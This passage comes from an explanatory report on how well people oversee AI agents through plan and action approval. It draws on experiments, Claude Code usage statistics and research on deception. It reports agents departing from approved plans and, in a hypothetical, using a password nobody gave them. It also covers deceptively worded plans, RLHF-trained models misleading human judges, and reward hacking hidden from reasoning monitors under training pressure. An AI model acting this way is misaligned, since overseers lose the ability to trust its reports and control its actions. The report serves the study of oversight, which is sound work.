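The confidence result has better support because a larger experiment also found it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a function and an assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. A language model wrote the assertions, and half were wrong.

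The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, for a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.6. They were equally confident in both cases, at around 4 out of 5.

Some of the assertions came with a plain-language comment explaining them. The comments didn't improve people's judgement overall. Poor comments, which left out a condition or described one that wasn't there, led to less accurate judgements than good ones. Yet people who read a poor comment were more confident than people who read none.

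### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

In the experiments with code, the agent made the mistake, but a web page can also be designed to cause one. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, video and social media pages, each with one manipulative design. For example, one page slipped an extra item into the basket, and another had the box for sharing personal data ticked by default.

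Twenty-two people each did eight of the tasks alone. For the other eight, they supervised Operator, a browsing agent from OpenAI, by watching a recording of its work beside a written account of its plan. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their results table people did better with the agent in ten tasks, equally well in four and worse in two. Across all 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised the agent. The 72% figure is similar to one from *SusBench* (2025), another test of manipulative designs, in which 29 people avoided 67.5% of them.

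The agent itself may account for much of the improvement. In an earlier phase, Operator had faced the same 16 pages without supervision. It avoided the manipulation on 11 of them and stopped to ask the user on the other five. The averages for these two groups of pages are very different.

| Designs | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator had avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
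| The five at which Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

The second row is closer to a real approval decision, because the agent left the choice to a person. People still did better than they had alone, but fell for the manipulation almost half the time.

Results varied within that group of five. Supervisors avoided a pre-ticked box 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervisors did worse on a page that wrongly implied they had to open an account, with 25% avoiding the trick compared with 40% of people working alone. Each group had 10 to 12 people, so the second difference amounts to one person.

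Supervisors often escaped a manipulation without recognising it. When the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, many gave up on the task, which counted as a success. Every page contained a manipulation, so the experiment couldn't measure how often supervisors would also give up on harmless tasks.

People also noticed less manipulation when they supervised the agent. They said they had seen nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to "attentional tunnelling", in which people look only at the path the agent has chosen. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent picked and overlooked the pressure tactics attached to the others. Two inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened.

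One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then looked at the page again later and realised they might be too small. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

The display made this worse. Eight participants said they switched between the written account and the live page, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Participants put effort into working out what the agent was doing, which left less for judging whether the page could be trusted.

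### How rare the flaws were and what people expected

The detection rates in these experiments range from 13.6% to 85%, and the experiments differ in almost every respect that could explain it.

| Experiment | What people saw | How common flaws were | What people expected | Flaws stopped or fixed | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command at a time, during coding work | One prompt per session | An evaluation, with no hint of its purpose | 13.6% | Not reported |
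| Yan, approval of every action | A plain description of one action | 7 of 18 actions | A study of working with an AI assistant | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | A short description of one action | Half of the requests | A series of requests to approve or deny | 45% | 8.3% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code that they could run | Four of six tasks, two of them silently | An incomplete test, then feedback halfway through | 39% of silent flaws | Not reported |
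| Kaufman and colleagues | A function and an assertion about it | Half of the assertions | A question about whether each one was correct | 49% | 26% |
| Tang and colleagues, supervision | A recording and a written account | Every page | No warning | 85% | No sound pages to reject |

The most informative contrast is between the first and third rows. People blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, although the danger was obvious to anyone who read them. They blocked 45% of the unsafe requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, many of which looked harmless.

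The rarity of flaws probably explains part of the gap. People have more reason to read a request carefully after refusing two of the last four than after approving 30 harmless commands in a row. But the testers also had coding to do, while the volunteers only had to judge requests, and the experiments on complacency suggest that divided attention matters a great deal. None of these studies changed only how often flaws appeared, so they can't separate the two causes.

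Expectations can also change within a session. Some of the programmers checked more carefully after learning that code they had been confident about was wrong, and one concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in a reviewer, but it may depend on being in an experiment, because months could pass at work between errors of this kind.

More information about the agent's steps seems to help people when the flaw is in those steps, but it can't help much when the problem is an option the agent never considered. Hossain and colleagues improved people's decisions by showing them the history behind an action. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a full recording of the agent's work drew people's attention away from everything the agent had ignored.

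### Which findings carry over to plans

The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how many bad plans people would stop, because plans arrive much less often than commands and users reject far more of them. Someone who reads three plans a day will not be as tired as someone answering a fiftieth prompt. But the testers also missed most dangerous commands early in their sessions, so having few requests to answer does not guarantee that people pay attention. If agents become reliable enough that one plan in 100 has a serious flaw, someone who reads three plans a day will see a seriously flawed one about once a month.

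Overconfidence is the finding most likely to apply to plan approval. People were overconfident when they reviewed finished code, assertions and, in the earlier experiments on Magentic-UI, records of a browsing agent's work. A person approving a plan has even less evidence to correct their impression, because nothing has run yet. The result for poor comments is also worrying, because a plan is largely a model's description of work that the reader can't inspect. If the shop's agent wrote "merge duplicate records safely", the word "safely" could reassure the owner without adding any information.

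Every flaw in a plan is also silent, meaning that no failed test or warning prompts the reader to look for it. Programmers who found silent flaws in code usually found them by producing evidence, often by running an example. The owner can't run a plan. They can ask the agent which customers it would merge, or look up two married customers themselves, but only if they think to check.

Few people would spot that a comparison in the scheduling code should exclude the exact moment when a class ends. A mistake that small would seldom appear in a plan, so approving the plan could not prevent it. The flaws that do appear in plans, such as deleting the only fallback, are larger and need less technical skill to understand. This is a reason to expect people to detect visible flaws in plans more often than silent flaws in code, although He and colleagues' results for the currency plan show that this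 isn't guaranteed.

The effect of skill in the task probably carries over as well. Frequent use of agents didn't help the programmers find flaws, and in the study by He and colleagues, people who had used language models more were no better at judging plans. An owner who has moved a database before, or who knows how the bookkeeper works, should have a better chance of judging a plan correctly than one who has only approved many plans.

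Attentional tunnelling could be worse with plans, because a plan normally describes only the route the agent has chosen, whereas the buyers of bin bags could see the other products on the page. The shop's plan ends by deleting the old database. An owner who reads it step by step will decide whether that is the right way to finish, but may never consider keeping the old server for another month.

The supervisors' habit of giving up when something looked odd is better suited to plan approval than to later checks. If the owner stops before the work starts, they lose a few minutes and need another draft. If they stop halfway through the move, when each server has only some of the records, the website might be unable to use either server.

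## Whether an approved plan describes what the agent will do

Approving a good plan gives the owner control only if the agent follows it. Claude Code's automated reviewer has no listed rule for comparing an action with the approved plan, so whether the plan is followed depends largely on the agent. In recent tests, agents often skipped steps of their own plans or took them in the wrong order.

### Omission, departure and deception

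The shop's plan includes copying the customer records but doesn't specify how the agent will do it. If the agent uploads them to a public file-sharing service along the way, it has still followed every step, even though the owner never agreed to the upload. This omission lets the agent do more than the owner expected, as the cockpit automation did with pilots. Developers also report coding agents that go beyond the task.

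A departure is an action that conflicts with the plan, such as deleting the old database before comparing the totals. A deceptive plan is worded so that the approver will misjudge what the agent will do. Suppose step 6 read "remove unused data", but the billing program still used that data. The wording would be an honest mistake if the agent had never opened the billing program, but deceptive if the agent knew the program used the data and chose those words because the owner would accept them. The owner could not tell which from the wording alone.

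A plan has to leave out some detail, because one that listed every command would take as long to read as the work takes to watch. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites. The agents' plain-language plans averaged 5.5 steps, which took about 12 actions to carry out. Most of the missing detail would be clicks that no approver cares about. But about one action in six took the agent outside the website that the task required, and an approver could not predict that from a step such as "find the store's opening hours".

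### How often agents carry out their own plans

The most direct test of whether agents depart from their plans is *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026). The study had three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, write plans and then carry them out. None is among the strongest models now available. The tasks came from four standard benchmarks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified).

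In the main test, the agent received its plan as text, then chose actions one at a time, seeing each result before choosing the next. Nothing forced it to follow the plan. A rule-based checker later matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if the agent carried out every step that the checker could score, in the planned order. Extra actions between steps didn't affect whether the run passed.

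The table shows the share of runs that passed, with the range across the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| Software bugs | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

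The WebArena figures are less certain than the others because the paper's text gives a higher, narrower range of 66–69% for all plans. The abstract's range of 22–45% for the other three benchmarks also leaves out Gemma's 12% on software bugs.

If the shop's agent behaved like the ones in this experiment, it would probably skip or reorder at least one of the six steps in its plan. No person approved the plans in the experiment, but the setup resembles a product that records the owner's approval and then leaves the agent to work on its own.

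Completion could decline sharply with length even if agents followed each step as reliably in long plans as in short ones, because a single missed step fails the whole run. If an agent carried out each step correctly 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete 0.8⁵ = 33% of five-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. Those figures are close to the Mind2Web results. Tasks with longer plans are probably also harder.

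Oota and colleagues then built programs that enforce a plan by giving the agent one part at a time. This kept the parts in order and often improved the results. On the household chores, DeepSeek succeeded 48% of the time when it had the plan only as text, and 84% when a program divided the task into subtasks and assigned them in order. On software bugs, the same change raised its success rate from 36% to 44%.

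Enforcing a plan didn't guarantee that the agents would finish it. When they had to follow a fixed plan for the household chores, they completed 86–93% of the steps but the whole plan in only 54–73% of tasks, because each task allowed a limited number of actions. For the shop owner, stopping halfway through step 3 could be very bad, because some customers would be missing from the new database. Stopping just before step 6 would be harmless and only leave a spare database.

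### What an adherence score can hide

Whether an agent followed its plan is partly a matter of opinion. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 runs of household chores, and the two agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35). The automatic checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and a company might find it hard to check a promise that its agent would never depart from a plan.

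People agree more easily on which broad phase of work an action belongs to. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose standing instructions included a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Two researchers and an automatic method sorted a sample of actions into these phases and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. Because the agent didn't write the plan, these results concern whether it follows someone else's plan.

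Liu and colleagues score adherence with three fractions:

- coverage: the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once
- order: the largest share of planned phases that it began in the right order
- fidelity: the number of planned phases, divided by that number plus any kinds of work that the plan did not include

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$\text{adherence} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

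Suppose the shop's agent skips the comparison of totals and, when a password fails, searches the owner's files for another. If the six steps count as phases, coverage and order are both 5/6, and fidelity is 6/7 because the agent did one unplanned kind of work. The score is still (5/6 × 5/6 × 6/7)^(1/3), or about 0.84, even though the agent dropped the only check for missing customers and used a password that nobody gave it. It would have received the same score if it had instead skipped a less important step and tidied up some temporary files.

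The models differed in how they departed from the plan. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added work of its own. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug and seemed to adapt its approach to the problem's difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no work of its own but often skipped phases or changed their order. An owner who switches models may therefore have to watch for different departures from the plan.

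Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and improved results. This suggests that the agent sometimes departs from the plan because the plan influences it less as error messages and file contents fill the session. On a second, harder set of bugs, adherence to the plan was 13% lower on average.

Liu and colleagues also found that adding relevant steps early in the plan, such as running the project's existing tests first, sometimes made the agents do worse, particularly if the steps didn't fit the model's usual way of working. Agents also did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Some of the harm from people's edits to plans may therefore come from a mismatch with the model, even when the edits are reasonable.

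An approved plan may also stop describing what an agent will do if the agent revises it while working. In the experiment by Oota and colleagues, agents that could rewrite the remaining steps after each action completed 100% of their planned steps on the household chores. But the scoring rubric compares the agent's actions with the revised plan, so an agent could score perfectly while following a plan that its approver has never read.

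The quality of a plan is also a poor guide to whether the task will succeed. A language model scored the plans for quality, and the scores barely correlated with success on the household chores (at most 0.18). DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3, yet the agent succeeded only 48% of the time when nothing enforced them. Most plans scored near the top, so the scores varied too little to be much use for predicting success, and an approver who sees mostly polished plans has the same difficulty.

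### When the agent should change the plan and when it should ask

An agent writes its plan before it has seen everything, so an agent that never departed from its plan would be a poor tool. In the study by Aghzal and colleagues, agents that revised their plans once, after exploring the website, completed substantially more tasks. Yet the share of plain-language steps that matched a step in the reference plans, which were based on experts' notes, fell from 71% to 65%. The agents had learned something about the site that made a less conventional plan work better.

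Even when it was given good reference plans, the main agent, which ran on the small model GPT-5-nano, completed every step in only 38.5% of cases. Much of the trouble came from individual actions. About a third of the agent's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the addresses it tried to open directly led nowhere. Someone approving those plans could have read them carefully and found nothing wrong.

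Revising a plan doesn't always help. Oota and colleagues compared agents that followed a fixed plan with agents that revised theirs after each step. On the household chores, revising improved the success rate for all three models, by between 3.5 and 11.2 percentage points. On software bugs, two of the three models did better with a fixed plan. Qwen resolved 30% of the bugs with a fixed plan and 24% when it revised the plan after each step.

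Deciding which changes need the owner's agreement is harder. It would be reasonable to require a new approval before the agent uses access or data that the plan didn't include, drops a check, does something it can't undo, or changes the result the owner will get. Other changes can go in the final report.

| What the shop's agent finds | What it could do | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The export keeps timing out | Copy the records in smaller batches | No, because the result and the checks stay the same |
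| The new service rejects an old date format | Convert the dates and keep the originals | No, but the owner should hear about it afterwards |
| The export needs a password it doesn't have | Look for another login | Yes, because the owner hasn't granted that access |
| The totals don't match | Carry on with the new database | Yes, because the comparison was there to prevent this |
| The billing program uses the old database | Move billing too, or keep the old server | Yes, because this is a decision about the business |

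The last row shows why it isn't enough to check whether actions match the plan. Deleting the old database is step 6, so the agent would be following the plan exactly. But it has since learned that the owner's approval rested on a false assumption, so it should ask again.

A rule like this depends on the agent recognising that something important has changed. Agents that repeat a failed action several times, as some did in the web study, aren't good at this. Aghzal and colleagues recommend giving agents a way to signal uncertainty or ask for clarification, so that they don't have to click or search at every step. Turan's simulation suggests that asking too often also has drawbacks.

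### Why a deceptive plan is harder to catch

A careful reader will catch some of the mistakes in a plan, since mistakes arise independently of what the approver is likely to notice. A misleading plan is harder to catch because its wording has been through some kind of selection for getting past a reader.

Training on human approval can make flawed plans harder to catch, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an owner catches 70% of flawed plans when the wording is plain and 10% when it is reassuring. If the agent uses both styles equally often, the owner catches 40% overall. If training then makes each style more common in proportion to how often the owner approves it, the mix shifts. The owner approves 30% of flawed plans with plain wording and 90% of those with reassuring wording, so after one round of training, three-quarters of flawed plans use reassuring wording and the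 owner catches only 25%. After a second round, the owner catches 16%. This happens even though the owner reads as carefully as before, and the agent need not have intended to deceive anyone.

The approver also depends on the agent for most of the evidence. An owner worried about step 6 would naturally ask the agent whether anything else uses the old database. An honest agent would look and might find the billing program, but a deceptive one could give a false answer that leaves the owner more confident than before. The agent also writes the comparison of totals and the final report. To check independently, the owner would have to ask the bookkeeper, look at the server's record of connections, or restore a backup.

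Rejecting the plan may not help much either. The owner's objection helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but an agent that is only trying to get its plan approved can learn from the same objection which wording to avoid.

Enforcing an approved plan offers some protection against deception, even when people can't recognise the deception from the text. If a deceptive plan misstates what the agent will do, the agent must eventually depart from it, and someone comparing its actions with the plan could notice. A vague plan may leave no departure to find, but an approver can refuse to accept vague steps. Enforcement offers less protection when every action matches the plan and the false part concerns the consequences, such as a claim that nobody uses the data.

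### People judging misleading text

The best-known experiment on this kind of selection used answers and computer programs rather than plans. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method that rewards a model for responses people are likely to approve. They did not tell the models to mislead anyone.

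In one test, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In another, ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge a short program and could run it on their own examples. Each group judged work from before and after the extra training.

| Test | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
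| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | Up by 18.3 percentage points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the work after training, although it was correct only slightly more often. In the worst case, their judgments were less accurate than chance. They were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers.

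These models were small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may not apply to a current agent or to an owner with more time to review. The reason for the effect is still relevant, because an agent whose training rewards approved plans would be under the same kind of pressure. More recently, Kaufman and colleagues found that poor comments made programmers more confident, a sign that a bad explanation can reassure people, though their study involved no training for approval.

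Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that had been almost perfect at finding flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It did no better than chance in their own experiment, where the model's work had become misleading through ordinary training.

### Why written reasoning is not a plan

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but an approver cannot reliably use it to tell whether a plan is honest. Reasoning helps the model work something out, and a user may never see it. It may include the agent's reasons for a step, which a plan often omits, but there is no outside record of those reasons to compare it with. A plan is written for someone who has to approve it, and it lists future actions that can later be compared with what happened.

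A model's written reasoning is already an incomplete guide, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests, and it may become a worse one if training penalises what the model writes. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at what happened to "reward hacking", meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

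*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably made the model mention them less often.

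If the signs in the solutions give a fair count of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. The number mentioned fell from 89 to about 80, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common.

This was one small run, and it concerned reasoning rather than plans, but it is still a warning for companies that might use rejected plans as training data. If users reject every plan that openly includes deleting a fallback, training could produce agents that stop deleting fallbacks, or agents that still delete them but stop mentioning it. The rejection rate would fall in both cases, so the company would have to check what the agents did to know which had happened.

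### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people approve an agent's plan that was written to mislead them. The flawed plans in the experiments by He and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues contained mistakes rather than deliberate deception, so the detection rates probably overstate how often people would detect a deceptive plan, though by how much is unknown.

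The closest recent work is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tests whether people and AI models working together can recognise a deceptive assistant better than either can alone. The test cases include agents that pursue a hidden harmful goal while completing an ordinary task, and an assistant that is presented as a helpful tutor but steers people towards unsafe actions. These tests concern an assistant's behaviour, whereas an approver has to decide before the agent acts. The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected people alone and AI alone to score below about 85%, so the scores can't show how well people detect deception in general.

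Evidence is lacking even though *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, treats deception as a risk that experiments have already demonstrated, including in agents. The survey defines deception as causing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why good examples are scarce. To test a detector, researchers need cases that are clearly honest and cases that are clearly deceptive, but a false statement may be only an error, and a model told to play a deceptive character may simply be following instructions.

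This is a serious obstacle to measuring how often agents deceive people. It matters less for measuring how often people would notice the deception, because researchers could write the misleading plans themselves and so know which ones they were. They could give one group a plan with a plainly worded flaw, give another group the same plan with the flaw worded misleadingly, and compare how often each group catches it. The failure of Wen and colleagues' detector is still a reason for caution, because people who learn to spot a researcher's misleading plans might miss those that training produces.

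## Records of how people use approval steps

Usage records cover far more people than the experiments do, and those people were doing their own work. The records' main weakness is that nobody has marked which plans and actions were flawed. Most of the published figures also come from Anthropic, which makes the agent being studied and has since replaced most of its approval prompts with an automated check.

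### What the 39% could mean

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic suggests that many people approve the prompts by reflex and review plans more carefully.

The two rates are hard to compare because one task might involve a single plan and dozens of prompts. If a user independently rejects 3% of prompts, the chance that they reject at least one of 30 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, so a typical task could be more likely to include a rejected prompt than a rejected plan. The users probably differ too, because anyone who works in Manual mode gets prompts, but people usually have to ask for a plan, and those who ask are more likely to want to discuss it.

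The option for rejecting a plan, "No, keep planning," doesn't cancel the task, and a user who only has a question might well choose it.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted rejections. If it counts every version of a plan separately, one long discussion can produce several. For example, if 100 tasks all end with an approved plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about 64 rejections among 164 plans. Those rejections could come from 64 users who each sent a plan back once, or from 20 users who sent theirs back about three times each while the other 80 approved the first version they saw.

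An older record from the software company Atlassian has a much lower rejection rate. According to *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024), engineers approved an agent's plans for 433 of 527 issues, or 82%. This counts issues (requests to change the software) rather than versions of a plan, so the two companies' figures may be closer than they look. In a separate offline test on Atlassian's own issues, the planner found on average only 30% of what it should have (its recall), so engineers may have approved many incomplete plans.

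There are at least four reasons why the shop owner might reject a plan, and each would leave different traces.

| Reason | What the owner does | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| An error | Notices that merging duplicates would combine married couples | An expert finds the same flaw, and the next version fixes it |
| A preference | Asks for the move to happen at night | Both versions would have worked |
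| A need for detail | Asks how long the site will be offline | The next version has the same steps with more explanation |
| A changed mind | Decides to move the billing program too | The owner's message changes the original request |

All four give the owner some control over the work, but only the first involves detecting a flaw. A company could begin to separate them by classifying the message that follows each rejection and comparing the two versions of the plan. It would also need expert grades for a sample of approved plans, and a record of edits, because a simple count might record only an approval when the owner deletes step 6 in a text editor and then approves the rest.

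A small study has classified requests in this way. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 developers to plan new features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. For one of their two tasks, each developer used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developers made 54 separate requests in that mode.

| What the developers wanted | Requests |
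|---|---|
| A change to how the plan was presented | 12 |
| Clarification | 11 |
| To steer the agent or the session | 8 |
| To correct or add something the software must do | 7 |
| To limit how the agent would implement the feature | 7 |
| Tests or other evidence | 6 |
| More detail | 3 |

Only seven of the 54 requests (13%) corrected or added required behaviour, and that category includes both errors and new wishes. If people rejected plans in Claude Code for the same mix of reasons, they would be sending back about 5% of plans to correct or add required behaviour, not 39%. This estimate is rough because the developers were working on somebody else's project and most of their requests weren't formal rejections. They sent 29 messages about their plans and rejected a plan only three times, so a count of rejections would have missed most of their review.

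### How people stop approving actions

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the rejection rate had fallen by more than half. People may have become less careful, but the agent, its users and the kinds of action that trigger a prompt may also have changed.

Many users have set up Claude Code to ask for approval less often. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python or Node, which can run almost any code. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of users with rules, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be as low as about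 24% or as high as about 48%.

A rule that lets the agent run Python without approval is broader than it looks, because a Python script can delete a database. The shop owner might add the rule to stop being asked about a harmless test script, and weeks later the agent could use Python to delete customer records without asking.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses nearly all checks. This figure includes people who did so only once, so it doesn't measure how much work went unsupervised. 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which is the best measure of how much work begins without prompts. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines, where an agent could do little damage.

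These habits make the plan more important for anyone who still asks for one. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if a user starts a session with bypass permissions enabled, the option to approve a plan also switches the session to "no further prompts", so the plan may be the last thing the user approves. Anthropic's August article doesn't report how many sessions include a plan, so it is unclear how many people have kept this check after giving up the others.

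### More auto-approval and more interruptions

People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined both approvals and interruptions among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

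Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check actions in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a person can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The same figures could also arise if people were supervising less. Someone who has turned off approval prompts can no longer reject an action at the prompt, so some of their rejections will become interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, which would give them more to correct. And if their turns contain twice as many actions, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action.

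The most experienced users are also an unusual group. To reach 750 sessions between late September and mid-February, a person had to start about five a day. People who lost work early because they trusted the agent too much may have stopped using it.

Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. A model classified 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

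By contrast, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have paid less attention, or they may have had less to correct.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They therefore objected about ten times as often after a turn as during it, which is too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

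People pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote more of it themselves. This is good evidence that heavy users of agents don't simply stop paying attention, but users who object often can still miss many problems. Commits (saved changes) from sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. An automatic scanner produced these counts, and the tasks may have differed.

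The agent can also stop by itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. But Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users in their study interrupted it. The two studies had different users and may have defined a question differently.

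Agents may now stop less often. In auto mode, Anthropic nudges Claude Code to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. An agent that would previously have asked the shop owner about duplicate email addresses might now choose an answer itself.

The records fit a change in supervision better than a complete loss of it. They don't show whether experienced users stop a larger or smaller share of serious mistakes. Researchers could find out by collecting cases where agents attempted harmful actions and comparing the share that new and experienced users stopped in time. Users would have to act quickly to stop some of these actions. The shop owner could interrupt a long export halfway through, but deleting a database may take only a second.

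Other uses of agents show a similar decline in direct oversight as tasks get harder. Anthropic examined records from businesses and developers who build on its models, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that made 1,000 tool calls would take about eight irreversible actions.

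### Who makes the decisions

People could give up most action prompts and still control the work if they made the important decisions in advance. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) looked at who decided what in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions were about things like which files to change and which commands to run.

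On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. At these rates, if the database move required ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the agent would make three of the planning decisions and 32 of the execution decisions. A good plan could show the owner those three planning decisions, but only a few of the 32 execution decisions.

This is encouraging for plan approval, because people already seem to exercise most of their control at the level a plan describes. But they may do so mainly through their original request and later messages. The study covered interactive sessions of every kind, and only 14% were mainly about planning or exploring, so it doesn't show that an approval step gave users their 70%.

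It can also be unclear who made a decision. If the agent proposes merging duplicates and the owner clicks "yes", a model could reasonably attribute the decision to either of them. If the model credited users with whatever they approved, the 70% would include decisions that people rubber-stamped.

The percentages also count every decision equally. The rule for merging duplicates, for example, could count as a mere technical detail. If neither the owner nor the agent thinks about the billing program, the model has no decision to list.

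The agent did more between messages when users left the planning to it. It took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. It also did more for people who knew the subject well, taking about 12 actions per prompt for experts and about five for novices. The study measured expertise at the task rather than experience with Claude Code. If experienced users' turns are also longer, that could account for much of the rise in interruptions.

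Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. This fits the earlier finding that skilled programmers fix more hidden flaws. However, the model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent, which may explain some of the link.

Human checks on these classifications are limited. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

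### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the results of manual approval and auto mode in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to have their data analysed. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

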